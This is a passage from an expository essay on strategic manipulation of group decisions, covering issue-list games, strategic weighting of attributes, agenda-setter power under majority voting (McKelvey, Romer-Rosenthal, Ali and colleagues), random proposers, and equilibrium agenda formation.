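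Adding an issue can backfire even if the member's favourite scores highest on it. Suppose a member prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and the other issues give X 0, Y 2 and Z 1.5, so Y is winning. Adding an issue that gives X 1, Y 0 and Z 0.9 changes the totals to 1, 2 and 2.4. X is still too far behind to win, and Z overtakes Y.

A member who prefers X to Y and Y to Z can still safely name any issue on which X scores at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z. Ties aside, naming such an issue can't produce a worse winner, because it never helps a less preferred option catch up with a more preferred one. Naming an issue whose scores run in the opposite order never helps the member. For all other issues, members have to guess what their colleagues will name, so their information about one another matters again.

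### Coalitions

When there are two options, supporters of one option gain nothing by coordinating under the shared or pooled list, because a single opponent can keep any issue off the shared list and put any issue on the pooled list. Under the majority list, a coalition of more than half the members can choose the whole list. They would get the same list without coordinating if each submitted a partisan list, but an agreement among them rules out the strange equilibrium in which everyone names only speed.

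With three options, the power to install any list matters more because it can bring back the majority cycle. Suppose each option has one issue on which it alone scores, and voters 1, 2 and 3 again rank the options x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. If the group's list contains only x's issue, x wins. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer z, so they can make z's issue the majority list by each naming only that issue. Voters 1 and 2 then switch to y's issue, and voters 1 and 3 switch back to x's. Two members can always gain by revising together, so the revisions never have to stop.

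An ally can also help keep an issue on the agenda in the striking procedure. In a committee of three or more, an issue disappears only if, for each list it is on, every member except the list's author strikes it. Suppose Clara joins the committee, also wants Mary, and names philosophy and logic, as Betty does. Alan strikes logic from both of their lists, but Betty and Clara strike philosophy from each other's lists, so logic remains in the versions they edited. Both of them strike references from Alan's list. The committee considers philosophy and logic, and hires Mary.

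Philosophy favours neither candidate, but it is useful to Betty and Clara because, if they had named only logic, the rule would have forced each of them to strike logic from the other's list. If Alan also had an ally, he could protect references in the same way, and the committee would again have all three issues and no decision.

### Members who must defend their lists

So far, members could name or omit any issue. In a real meeting, somebody may ask Alan why he suddenly cares about top speed. It is harder to challenge an omission, since a member can always say that the issue didn't seem important enough to mention. Suppose, then, that members can drop issues from their honest lists but can't add any. The best list is now the honest one without the issues that favour the rival.

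Alan lists safety and parking aid, and Betty lists fuel use and trunk space. The shared list is still empty. The pooled list now gives a tie at two each, because Alan can no longer restore speed after Betty drops it. He would have won if he could have named issues he didn't care about.

Under the pooled list with this restriction, an issue counts only if someone who thinks it relevant also supports the option it favours. Speed fails this test because only Betty thinks it relevant, and it favours the car she opposes. Requiring members to defend their issues keeps out issues that nobody thinks relevant, but it doesn't bring back those that members think relevant and have chosen to hide.

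To recover the honest lists, the group would also have to challenge omissions, which it could do if members had stated their criteria before they saw the options. Psychologists have used hiring decisions to test whether people shift their criteria to suit a candidate they already favour. If people do this without noticing, they may sincerely defend a partisan list.

### Strategic weights

In the closest published work on strategic use of issues, a manipulator can change how much each issue counts. This work belongs to multiple attribute decision making, a field that studies how to rank options from their scores on several attributes, or issues. Each attribute has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. An option's overall score is the weighted average of its attribute scores. Listing a single issue is the special case where its weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

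Dong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making*, consider one person who sets all the weights and wants a particular ranking. In a small example, three options have these scores on four attributes:

| | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Option 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.46 |
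| Option 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

Weights of 0.1, 0.45, 0.24 and 0.21 put option 1 first. Weights of 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 put option 2 first, and weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 put option 3 first.

To find out how far this can go, Dong and colleagues compute an option's ranking range, the best and worst positions it can reach under any weights. Their program gives each rival a variable that equals 1 if the rival scores higher than the option and 0 otherwise. The option's rank is one more than the sum of these variables, so the program finds the weights that minimize or maximize the sum. A second program finds the weights that produce a desired ranking with the least departure from a given set of honest weights, or shows that no weights can produce it.

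One study examined how 50 universities from the Academic Ranking of World Universities could rank under different weightings of its six attributes, which include prizes won by staff and papers published in *Nature* and *Science*. One university could only come first or second, while another could come anywhere from 1st to 47th. A university that ranked 18th under equal weights could rise to 8th if about three-quarters of the weight went to the number of indexed papers.

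Moving several options at once is harder than moving one. Four universities ranked 9th, 10th, 11th and 13th under equal weights. Each could reach 3rd, 4th, 5th and 6th respectively under some weights, but no single set of weights put all four there together. Dong and colleagues state that a single option can reach every position within its range. That claim needs an exception for rivals with identical scores, because they always overtake the option together and it skips a place.

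Their proposed defence is ordered weighted averaging, which weights scores by rank instead of by attribute. It sorts each option's scores from highest to lowest, then applies the first weight to the best score, whichever attribute it comes from, the second weight to the next best, and so on. A judging panel uses a version of this when it discards each gymnast's highest and lowest marks and averages the rest.

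A manipulator who uses ordered averaging can't reward an option for being strong on a particular attribute. In another example from the paper, three options each lead on at least one of four attributes, so ordinary weights can put any of them first. But when each option's scores are sorted from best to worst, option 1 beats option 2 at every position, and option 2 beats option 3. Ordered averaging therefore gives the same ranking for all weights. In simulations with randomly generated scores, Dong and colleagues found that ranking ranges were on average much wider under ordinary averaging than under ordered averaging.

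The protection has a drawback that the simulations don't measure. Ordered averaging treats all attributes alike, so it can't express the view that safety matters more than speed. In the car example, car 1 scores on three issues and car 2 on two, so car 1 would win or tie under any weights, and Betty's honest view that fuel use and trunk space are what matter couldn't affect the choice.

*Multiple Attribute Strategic Weight Manipulation With Minimum Cost* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2018) models manipulation in a group. Several experts each give a range for the weight of each attribute, and the group's weights are the average of the experts' weights. A manipulator can persuade experts to go outside their ranges, at a cost that rises with the distance. The model computes the lowest-cost way to reach a desired ranking.

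A manipulator who cares about only one option can get it into the desired position at no cost exactly when the experts' weight ranges already allow that position. If no weights would produce the position, the manipulation is impossible. Otherwise, the cost depends on which experts' ranges rule the position out. In an example with three experts and the same 50 universities, the manipulator could put one university in 3rd place at no cost. Moving another to 15th under ordered averaging cost 0.57, all for getting one expert to lower two weights from their minimums of 0.4 and 0.2 to almost zero.

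In the simulations, manipulation cost more on average under ordered averaging than under ordinary averaging. The gap grew as the experts stated more constraints and as the cost of persuasion rose. The experts' constraints are less clear under ordered averaging, however, because a statement such as "staff prizes deserve a weight of at least 0.2" refers to an attribute, and ordered averaging assigns weights to positions.

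Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) later extended this approach to project review as well as university rankings in *Exploring 2-rank strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making*. Wang and Ji (2023) applied a version of it to environmental assessment in *Robust Strategic Weight Manipulation Model with an Application to Environmental Assessment*. *Strategic manipulation in group decisions with pairwise comparisons* (2022) uses game theory to analyse a related method, in which group members compare items two at a time.

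In the models of Dong and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues, only one person is strategic. The experts in the group version hold honest views and change them if paid. If every expert instead set weights to win, and there were two options, the reasoning from the issue-list game would apply. The group's weights are the average of the experts' weights, so one option's lead over the other is the average of the leads that each expert's weights produce. Each expert then does best by putting all their weight on the issue where the option they favor leads by the most.

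With the hiring committee's original scores, Alan would put all his weight on references, where John leads by 4, and Betty would put all her weight on logic, where Mary leads by 10, so Mary would win. In the car example, each partner would pick one favourable issue with a lead of 1, and the cars would tie, although car 1 wins when the couple pools its lists. An option does better under pooling when more issues favour it, and under averaged weights when its largest lead is bigger and more people support it. Splitting trunk space into two issues helped Betty under the pooled list but would gain her nothing under averaged weights.

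## How far can one person steer a vote by controlling the agenda?

A chair who alone decides which options come to a vote, and in what order, has no competition in setting the agenda, unlike members who revise their issue lists and compete with colleagues who can do the same. How much the chair can gain depends largely on how far ahead the voters look and whether the chair must fix the agenda in advance.

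In the three-voter cycle from the first section, a chair who sets the order of votes can make any of the three options win. If the voters are sincere, the chair puts their own favourite last. If the voters are strategic, the chair puts last the option that their favourite beats.

### McKelvey's theorem

When a council decides how much to spend on roads and on parks, the possible budgets form a continuous range, and the chair can search it for a proposal that beats whatever the group has just chosen. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that a chair can use a series of majority votes to lead the group from any option to any other, unless some option at least ties every other. He assumed that options are points in a space of two or more dimensions and that each voter sincerely votes for whichever option is nearer to their ideal point. In 1979 he extended the result to preferences that need not depend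 on distance.

Suppose three councillors have these ideal budgets, in thousands: Fay wants 100 for roads and 100 for parks, Gus wants 140 and 100, and Hal wants 100 and 140. The current budget is 110 for each. The chair makes five proposals, each against the winner of the previous vote:

| Roads, parks | Distance from Fay's ideal | From Gus's ideal | From Hal's ideal | Votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
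| 110, 110 (current) | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | |
| 129, 129 | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | Gus, Hal |
| 129, 72 | 40.3 | 30.1 | 73.9 | Fay, Gus |
| 167, 110 | 67.7 | 28.8 | 73.4 | Gus, Hal |
| 34, 110 | 66.8 | 106.5 | 72.5 | Fay, Hal |
| 129, 205 | 108.9 | 105.6 | 71.2 | Gus, Hal |

Every proposal passes two to one, yet the council ends up with a budget that all three councillors like much less than the one they started with. To find each proposal, the chair draws a line through two councillors' ideal points, reflects the current budget across it, and moves the result slightly towards the line. Each proposal is slightly better for those two councillors but can be much worse for the third.

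The economist Charles Plott had already shown in 1967 how rarely a group is safe from this. If an odd number of voters have smooth preferences and an option is the ideal of exactly one of them, it can survive a majority vote against every small change only if the other voters can be paired so that the two in each pair want to move in exactly opposite directions. In the council, this would happen if Fay's ideal lay on the straight line between those of Gus and Hal. Her ideal budget would then beat every other, but moving it slightly off the line would bring the instability back. When options differ in only one respect, such as total spending, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their ideal, no option can beat the median voter's ideal in a majority vote.

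Political scientists often call McKelvey's result the "chaos theorem", but it establishes only that a path of majority votes exists. It does not imply that majority voting produces random results or that groups wander endlessly from one decision to another. Somebody still has to know the voters' preferences well enough to find the path and keep control of the proposals until the end. For example, if Fay could propose the original budget again after the fifth vote, it would win unanimously.

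The voters also have to keep voting sincerely while the votes go against them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) describes a later result, from McKelvey in 1986, that when voters are strategic, a setter who fixes the agenda in advance can reach only options near the starting point, and that the distance shrinks to nothing as the voters' ideals come together.

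### What strategic voters can be led to choose

Strategic voters limit the chair even when there are only a few options. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat rank four options as follows:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | z | w | x | y |
| Ben | x | y | z | w |
| Cat | y | z | w | x |

In pairwise majority votes, y beats z and w, z beats w and x, w beats x, and x beats y. Ali and colleagues use this example, and Barberà and Gerber (2017) use it with different letters in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation*.

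Under the amendment procedure, the first two options on the agenda face each other in a vote, the winner faces the third, and so on. To find the strategic winner, one can work backward from the end of the agenda. The last option is always a contender. An earlier option is a contender only if it beats every contender after it, and the earliest contender on the agenda wins.

With the agenda x, w, z, y, the last option, y, is a contender. Neither z nor w is a contender, because both lose to y. But x beats y, so x is a contender and wins. In the vote between x and z, Ann votes for x, although z is her favourite, because z would then lose to y, her last choice.

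The chair can also find orders that lead to y or to z, but none that leads to w. The only option that w beats is x, and z beats both w and x, so voting theorists say that z covers w. When every option is on the agenda, no order of amendment votes can get strategic voters to choose a covered option.

The options that strategic voters choose under at least one such order form the Banks set, named after the political scientist Jeffrey Banks, who described it in 1985. A chain starts with any option, adds one that beats it, then adds one that beats both, and continues until no option beats everything in the chain. The chain is then complete, and the last option added belongs to the Banks set. Starting from y and adding x gives a complete chain, since neither w nor z beats both, so x is a member. A chain that goes from x to w is incomplete because z beats both. No complete chain ends with w, so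 w is not a member.

In the three-option cycle, every option is in the Banks set, so strategic voting doesn't narrow the chair's choice. If one option beats all the others, it is called a Condorcet winner. It is then the only member of the set, and it wins whatever order the chair picks.

### Procedures and voting thresholds

Many parliaments use the successive procedure instead. Members vote yes or no on one option at a time, and the first option to win approval becomes the decision. Suppose the chair presents w, x, y and z in that order. If voting reached y, the group would accept it, because the only option left would be z, which loses to y. The group would therefore accept x to avoid y, and accept w to avoid x. Ann and Cat vote for w in the first vote, so w becomes the decision even though all three voters prefer z to w.

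The amendment procedure never leads strategic voters to an option when everybody prefers another one. Barberà and Gerber prove that an agenda setter can get every option through the successive procedure that the amendment procedure allows, and sometimes more. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, makes a similar point about Congress, where many agendas don't follow the amendment pattern. A theory that includes the other types of agenda allowed by parliamentary practice gives the setter more influence, even over strategic voters.

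*Strategic Partitioning and Manipulability in Two-Round Elections* (2026) models another design, in which a setter splits the candidates into two equal halves, the voters choose a winner from each half, and the two winners meet in a final. The setter must choose the split before knowing how anyone will vote. Even a setter who knew how Ann, Ben and Cat ranked the options could make only y or z win this way if all three voted sincerely.

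A group might hope to weaken the setter by requiring more than a simple majority. Barberà and Gerber examine this by varying the number of votes that an option needs to defeat one that comes later on the agenda. If it falls short, the later option stays, as a status quo would. In one of their examples, two voters rank the options z, y, x, two rank them y, x, z, and one ranks them x, z, y. A setter who chooses the order can get these results from strategic voters:

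| Votes needed, out of five | Amendment procedure | Successive procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, y or z | x, y or z |
| 2 | y or z | x, y or z |
| 3 (simple majority) | x, y or z | x, y or z |
| 4 | y or z | y or z |
| 5 (unanimity) | x, y or z | x, y or z |

When an option needs four of the five votes to win, the setter can't get x, because four voters prefer y to x and x can't win four votes against any other option. Under unanimity, the setter can get x by putting it last on the agenda, because the last option stays unless all five voters prefer another. A high threshold protects the status quo, and the setter gains power by choosing which option is the status quo.

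Barberà and Gerber find that simple majority voting makes the order of the agenda irrelevant for the widest range of preferences. When the order does matter, no vote threshold is always best at limiting the agenda setter, and sometimes a threshold below a majority works better than a majority. Their case for the amendment procedure over the successive one is stronger because it holds for every threshold.

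### Take it or leave it

If an option can beat all the others, a chair who dislikes it has to keep it off the ballot. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this power in votes on public spending. A setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes one budget. If at least half of the voters approve, it takes effect. Otherwise the district gets a fallback budget set by law. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the setter knows the voters' preferences, that everyone votes, and that the setter wants the largest budget that will pass. The setter need not be selfish, since a superintendent may sincerely believe that schools deserve more money.

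Suppose the fallback budget is 20, the median voter's ideal is 50, and each voter prefers whichever budget is closer to their own ideal. The setter can get 80. The halfway point between 20 and 80 is 50, so every voter whose ideal is above 50 votes yes, and the median voter is indifferent and lets it pass. A proposal of 81 would fail because the median voter would prefer 20. If the voters could choose among all budgets, they would settle on 50, but they can only choose between the setter's proposal and the fallback.

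| Fallback budget | Largest budget that passes, or the fallback if nothing larger can pass |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 |

These figures assume that voters dislike overspending and underspending equally. A median voter who minded overspending more would reject 80 and force the setter to offer less. The general result requires only that each voter likes a budget less the further it moves from their ideal in either direction. When the fallback is below the median ideal, lowering it never reduces the budget that passes, and usually raises it. When the fallback is at or above the median ideal, the setter can't do better than the fallback.

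Romer and Rosenthal conclude from this that letting officials levy some tax without asking the voters can leave most voters better off, because voters then have less to fear from rejecting a proposal. In the table, raising the fallback from 20 to 40 lowers the final budget from 80 to 60, closer to what the median voter wants.

School finance in Oregon offered a test of the model. Districts had to ask voters to approve spending above a legal limit, which started from a base tied to the district's 1916 spending and grew by 6% a year. The limit varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with current needs, and it was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's budget in dollar terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited the setters' ability to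 win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The model predicts this result, and the evidence comes from real elections in which the fallback changed while the setters still controlled the proposals.

### Changing the agenda as the votes come in

The setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model makes a single proposal, while Ali and colleagues study a setter who makes several. In each round, the setter proposes an option against the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. Only the winner of the last round takes effect. The setter has no vote, but can choose each proposal after seeing the earlier results. The voters are strategic, and the setter can't make binding promises about later proposals.

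In the example of Ann, Ben and Cat, z is the first default and the setter prefers w to x, x to y and y to z. If the setter has to fix the proposals in advance, they can get x by proposing x and then y, but they can't get w. If they have three rounds and can adapt the proposals as they go, they get w.

The table gives the final result for each default and each number of remaining rounds:

| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
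|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

In the last round, the setter proposes their favourite among the options that beat the default. They propose y if the default is z, x if it is y, and w if it is x. These results make up the first column.

With two rounds left and z as the default, the setter proposes y. If it passes, the last round moves the group from y to x. If it fails, the last round moves the group from z to y. The voters are therefore choosing between x and y as final outcomes, and a majority prefers x, so the proposal passes.

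With three rounds left, the setter again proposes y. The remaining two rounds lead to w if y passes and to x if it fails. Ann and Cat prefer w to x, so they vote yes. The setter then proposes x and finally w, and both pass for the same reason.

All three voters prefer the starting point, z, to the final outcome, w. Rejecting the first proposal wouldn't save z, because the setter would still have two rounds to reach x. The voters could keep z if they all agreed to reject every proposal, but Ben and Cat would want to break the agreement in the last round, when they could get y instead. Ali and colleagues leave open how far organised voting blocs would weaken the setter.

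Ali and colleagues call a decision manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. Suppose there are finitely many options, nobody is indifferent between any two of them, and the number of rounds is at least the number of options minus one. Then the setter gets their favourite from every starting point if and only if the decision is manipulable. Ali and colleagues assume, as is usual, that people vote as if their own vote decided the matter. They prove similar results for continuous ranges of options, where the setter can get as close as they like to their favourite if there are enough rounds.

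Decisions about money are easy to manipulate. Suppose three voters each hold a third of a budget and the setter holds nothing. If indifferent voters accept, the setter can take the first voter's share with the votes of the other two. The first voter then has nothing to lose, so the setter can take the second voter's share with the votes of the first and third. The third share goes the same way:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter |
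|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After round 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ali and colleagues show that the setter can steer the vote here even when voters look ahead, and that three rounds are enough for groups of any size if the rule requires no more than a two-thirds majority. With higher thresholds, the setter just needs more rounds, unless some voter has a veto. A setter can therefore gain by attaching side payments to a decision that isn't about money.

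A decision with three or more dimensions is almost always manipulable if voters prefer options closer to their ideals. This holds even if the voters nearly agree and the setter wants something far from all their ideals. A setter facing a decision with one or two dimensions can add another dimension, even one on which the default is already what the setter wants.

### When the setter's power fails

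With one dimension, no change to an option between the median voter's ideal and the setter's ideal benefits both the setter and a majority. In the earlier example, a superintendent who has reached 80 can't find a larger budget that a majority prefers, so extra rounds wouldn't help. In two dimensions, the condition fails whenever the setter's ideal lies outside the area that the voters' ideals enclose.

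The setter's inability to commit to future proposals can also be a handicap. Ali and colleagues change the majority preferences in the four-option example so that x beats z and no option is better than x for both the setter and a majority. Starting from z, the setter now gets x, however many rounds there are. If the setter could commit to proposing w and then y, the voters would accept w to avoid y. Without that commitment, they know that if they reject w, the setter would rather propose x than y, so the threat of y isn't credible.

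A deadline is essential too. Suppose the original example has no last round, and voting ends only when the setter stops proposing changes or the voters reject one. If the group ever accepted x, the setter would then propose w, and w would pass. A majority prefers y to w, so the voters refuse to move from y to x. Starting from z, the setter gets only y. More rounds never hurt the setter as long as their number is limited, but having no limit is never better for the setter than a single round, and can be worse. A setter therefore has a reason to create a deadline, for example by tying a decision to one that can't wait.

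Ali and colleagues prove that the amendment and successive procedures lead to the same result when the setter can choose proposals as the votes come in. The choice between the two matters when the agenda is fixed, so switching procedures is a defence only against a setter who has to commit to an order.

### Choosing proposers at random

A different defence is to stop one person from making all the proposals. In *Voting with Random Proposers*, Gersbach and Valkanova (2024) suggest drawing a new proposer at random in each round. The proposer puts one option up against the previous winner, and the option that wins the last round takes effect. They assume that the options lie on a line, that voters prefer options closer to their ideals, and that everybody knows how those ideals are distributed.

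Suppose voters' ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the median is 50. In the last round, a default of 20 would let the proposer pass anything from 20 to 80, but nothing can beat a default of 50.

Suppose the first of two proposers has an ideal of 0 and the default is also 0. If the default stays at 0, the second proposer can get any result from 0 to 100, so the final result is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Gersbach and Valkanova measure a person's loss by the square of the distance from their ideal. The first proposer's average loss would then be about 3,333, compared with 2,500 if the result were 50. Even this most extreme proposer therefore does better by proposing 50, which wins the first vote and then can't lose.

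The same reasoning shows that the median voter's ideal wins in two rounds whenever the average and median ideals are close enough. When the distribution is more lopsided, some extreme proposers prefer to gamble on their own ideal. The procedure can then miss the median only if the first default is extreme and every proposer before the last round is extreme in the same direction. Fewer than half of the people are that extreme, so with six rounds the chance of five such proposers in a row is at most 1 in 32. The median therefore wins at least 96.8% of the time, provided the distribution isn't too lopsided for the proof to apply. Sincere and strategic voters choose the same winner in every round, so the result doesn't depend on how far ahead people look.

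The model has so many voters that no individual affects the distribution. In a small committee, a proposal could reveal something about where the median lies, and Gersbach and Valkanova expect the result to hold only approximately. They also expect that more rounds might be needed if people had to learn the distribution as they went.

Random proposers would stop the superintendent from getting 80 when the median voter wants 50. There is no such guarantee for the council's roads and parks or the division of a budget, where there may be no Condorcet winner. Gersbach and Valkanova suggest that random proposals might still help resolve cycles, but how people would behave strategically in that case is an open question.

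## Which agendas form when every voter can add to them?

Under Gersbach and Valkanova's procedure, a random draw decides who proposes next. Most committees instead let any member propose something at any time, and the agenda is finished when nobody wants to add to it.

Letting every voter add to the agenda makes its formation hard to analyse, as the political scientist Peter Ordeshook pointed out in 1993. A game theorist has to specify who decides, in what order and with what information. That is easy for voting on a fixed agenda, but Ordeshook called the process that produces the agenda "far less structured". One solution is to assume an order, as Banks and Gasmi did in 1987 for a committee of three whose members make one proposal each. Elizabeth Penn later allowed agendas of any length, for three people dividing a sum of money, and got different predictions, so assumptions about who may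 propose, and how often, can affect the predictions. *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2014) models a committee with no separate agenda stage. The committee votes on each proposal against the current default as soon as it is made, and stops when the proposers can't or won't change the default.

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2004), in *Equilibrium agenda formation*, keep the agenda stage but do not specify an order of moves. They ask only which agendas could be final, given what members expect to happen after each addition.

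### Working backwards from a complete agenda

In their model, an agenda is a list of options in the order in which members propose them. Members can add options but can't remove or repeat them, and the group votes when the list is final. The list must end once it contains every option. If it lacks one option, members can compare the winner if they stop with the winner if someone adds the missing option. Once the analyst has worked out the outcome for each of these lists, the same comparison works for lists that lack two options, and so on back to the start.

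At each point, members expect the list either to stop or to grow by one option and then continue as they would expect from the longer list. They can expect it to stop only if nobody prefers the result of any expected continuation to stopping, because a member who did would add something. Dutta and colleagues also require that, when there is more than one possibility, somebody likes the result of each expected addition at least as much as the result of another possibility. Every addition that meets this test counts as possible.

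They illustrate this with the three-voter cycle, in which voters 1, 2 and 3 rank the options x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. The status quo, x, starts on the list. Everyone votes sincerely, and the latest proposals are voted on first, so x always enters the voting last.

| Agenda, in order of proposal | Votes | Winner | Would anyone add to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | none | x | nobody gains |
| x, y | x beats y | x | nobody gains |
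| x, z | z beats x | z | voter 1 adds y |
| x, y, z | y beats z, x beats y | x | nothing is left |
| x, z, y | y beats z, x beats y | x | nothing is left |

The only agenda that lets z win is x, z, and it can't be final because voter 1 would add y, which beats z and then loses to x. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer z to x, but if they propose z, they should expect voter 1 to add y. The result is x in every case. Dutta and colleagues note that the fight over the Powell amendment roughly fits this pattern, with the amendment as y.

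In an earlier definition, from Miller, Grofman and Feld in 1990, an agenda is stable if nobody would gain by adding one option, supposing nothing else were added afterward. The agenda containing only x is then unstable, because voters 2 and 3 would propose z and expect it to win. Proposers look less far ahead under this definition than under the later one, much as sincere voters look less far ahead than strategic voters.

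Voter 1's defence of x would fail if every proposal needed a seconder. Nobody would second y, since both other voters prefer z to x, so z would win. The defence would also fail if voters were strategic, because z then wins when x enters last, as the first section showed. Dutta and colleagues argue that when voters are strategic, requiring seconders does not change which results are possible.

### What a Pareto-efficient rule guarantees

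Their main theorem covers Pareto-efficient voting rules, which never select an option when another option on the agenda is better for everyone. It also assumes that, for any two options, at least one voter prefers one to the other. Under these conditions, the results that can arise when everyone may add options are exactly those the group could get from complete agendas.

To see why, suppose members expect any addition to lead to a complete agenda on which v wins. They would stop earlier with a different winner w only if everyone preferred w to v. But w is also on the complete agenda, and a Pareto-efficient rule wouldn't choose v there if everyone preferred w. So somebody prefers v, and that person will add to the agenda. Members may still stop early, but only with a result that a complete agenda could also produce.

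If the order of proposals doesn't affect the vote, only one complete agenda matters, so only one result is possible. In the earlier example, x wins under plurality rule with 34% only if both y and z are on the ballot. If anyone can nominate, the supporters of x will make sure that they are. Free nomination therefore doesn't stop plurality rule from electing the option most voters like least. Dutta and colleagues prove that if a voting rule always picks an option that beats every other in pairwise votes, when there is one, then every equilibrium agenda leads to that option.

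For the amendment procedure with strategic voters, the possible outcomes are the Banks set, the same options that a chair could reach by ordering a complete agenda. In the example of Ann, Ben and Cat, those are x, y and z but not w. Letting every voter add to the agenda therefore doesn't always leave fewer possible outcomes than letting a chair control it, but the chair can no longer choose among them.

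The prediction is sometimes much more precise, especially when a status quo enters last. Dutta and colleagues apply their theorem to a 1987 model of local spending by Ferejohn, Fiorina and McKelvey. Suppose districts A, B and C each want a project worth 10 to them. The projects cost 6, 9 and 12, and the three districts split the cost of whatever the legislature builds.

| Projects built | Cost to each district | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain |
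|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (status quo) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| B | 3 | −3 | 7 | −3 |
| C | 4 | −4 | −4 | 6 |
| A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| A and C | 6 | 4 | −6 | 4 |
| B and C | 7 | −7 | 3 | 3 |
| all three | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A chair with sincere voters could use majority votes to lead the legislature from any of these eight packages to any other. But when every legislator can add packages and votes strategically, the legislature always funds A and B. The final vote is between the remaining package and the status quo, which beats every package with a single project. Of the four packages that can win that vote, the one with A and B beats the other three. In general, the legislature funds the cheapest bare majority of projects if that package beats building nothing.

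Elsewhere, the first person to speak can have a large advantage. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, a draft of the same paper, give an example with a status quo that everyone dislikes and five other options. Voter 1 ranks them a, c, b, d, e; voter 2 ranks them e, c, d, a, b; and voter 3 ranks them b, d, e, a, c. Under the amendment procedure with strategic voters, the first proposal settles the result:

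| First proposal | Final winner |
|---|---|
| a | d |
| b | a |
| c | e |
| d | c |
| e | b |

If b comes first, for example, only a and c beat it, and a beats c, so a wins whatever else the voters add. No voter does best by opening with their own favourite. Voter 1 gets a by proposing b first, voter 2 gets e by proposing c first, and voter 3 gets b by proposing e first. The consistency condition allows all five results. A stricter version assumes that voters don't make a proposal if another would certainly serve them better, and it allows only these three.

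The theorem doesn't cover sincere voting under the amendment procedure, because sincere voters can end up with an option that everyone likes less than another. Dutta and colleagues give one example in which free proposals prevent this result, although a chair could have produced it, and another in which it can still occur. They concede that it is odd to combine members who plan their proposals carefully with members who vote without looking ahead.

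### Candidates who withdraw

When the options are people, the agenda also depends on who agrees to run. Dutta and colleagues' earlier work on strategic candidacy, summarised in their 2004 paper, considered candidates who care about who wins even when they can't win themselves. They proved that under every non-dictatorial voting rule that elects a unanimous favourite, a losing candidate can sometimes change the winner by entering or leaving the race. In the plurality example, if candidate z prefers y to x, z can withdraw and make y win. The supporters of x would like to nominate z again, but z can usually decline. The guarantee for Pareto-efficient rules fails here because nobody can add a candidate who refuses to run. Dutta and colleagues found cases in which candidates' decisions to run lead to a result that is worse for everyone than another possible result, even under a Pareto-efficient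 voting rule.

### Leaving a question open

In all of these models, adding an option leaves the earlier ones available. Barberà Sàndez and Gerber, in *Deciding on what to Decide*, study agendas made up of issues instead. An issue is a question with two possible answers, such as whether to admit a candidate to a learned society or whether a constitution should guarantee a certain right. It stays open unless a member raises it, in which case the group has to vote for one answer or the other. A single member can raise an issue without anybody's consent, and nobody can then remove it. Each issue therefore has three possible results, and three issues have 27 possible combinations of results.

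Barberà Sàndez and Gerber usually make an assumption they call betweenness: other things being equal, a member prefers winning an issue to leaving it open, and leaving it open to losing it. This fits a member who regards an open issue as a gamble on winning or losing it later.

The analysis uses Dutta and colleagues' method of working backwards. Members raise issues one at a time, and the agenda can stop only if nobody prefers the result of any expected continuation. Members know how everyone will vote. Each member would like to raise every issue they expect to win, but has to consider what the others will raise in reply.

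Suppose Ida, Jon and Kim run a housing cooperative whose rules don't mention pets, subletting or parking in the courtyard. Ida has a dog, Jon sublets a room and Kim parks a van in the courtyard. Each of them would lose 5 from a ban on their own activity and gain 5 from explicit permission for it. They would gain 1 from a ban on either of the other two activities and lose 1 from explicit permission for it. They vote on each open question separately by simple majority, so every ban that comes to a vote passes two to one.

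| Questions raised | Ida | Jon | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pets | −5 | 1 | 1 |
| subletting | 1 | −5 | 1 |
| parking | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| pets, subletting | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| pets, parking | −4 | 2 | −4 |
| subletting, parking | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| all three | −3 | −3 | −3 |

If two questions are on the agenda, two members get −4 each and can improve to −3 by raising the third. If only pets are on the agenda, Ida gets −5. Raising another question will lead to all three, which gives her −3, so she raises one. Jon and Kim would do the same if subletting or parking were the only question. Raising any question therefore leads to all three, and everyone gets −3. Everyone prefers the 0 they get from an empty agenda, so nobody raises a question, although each ban would pass and each member wants two of them.

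Once Ida has lost the vote on pets, she has nothing left to lose by raising the other two questions and gains a little from each, so she would raise them even if she weren't vindictive. Jon and Kim can predict this, so all three stay silent without needing an agreement.

### How easily the silence breaks

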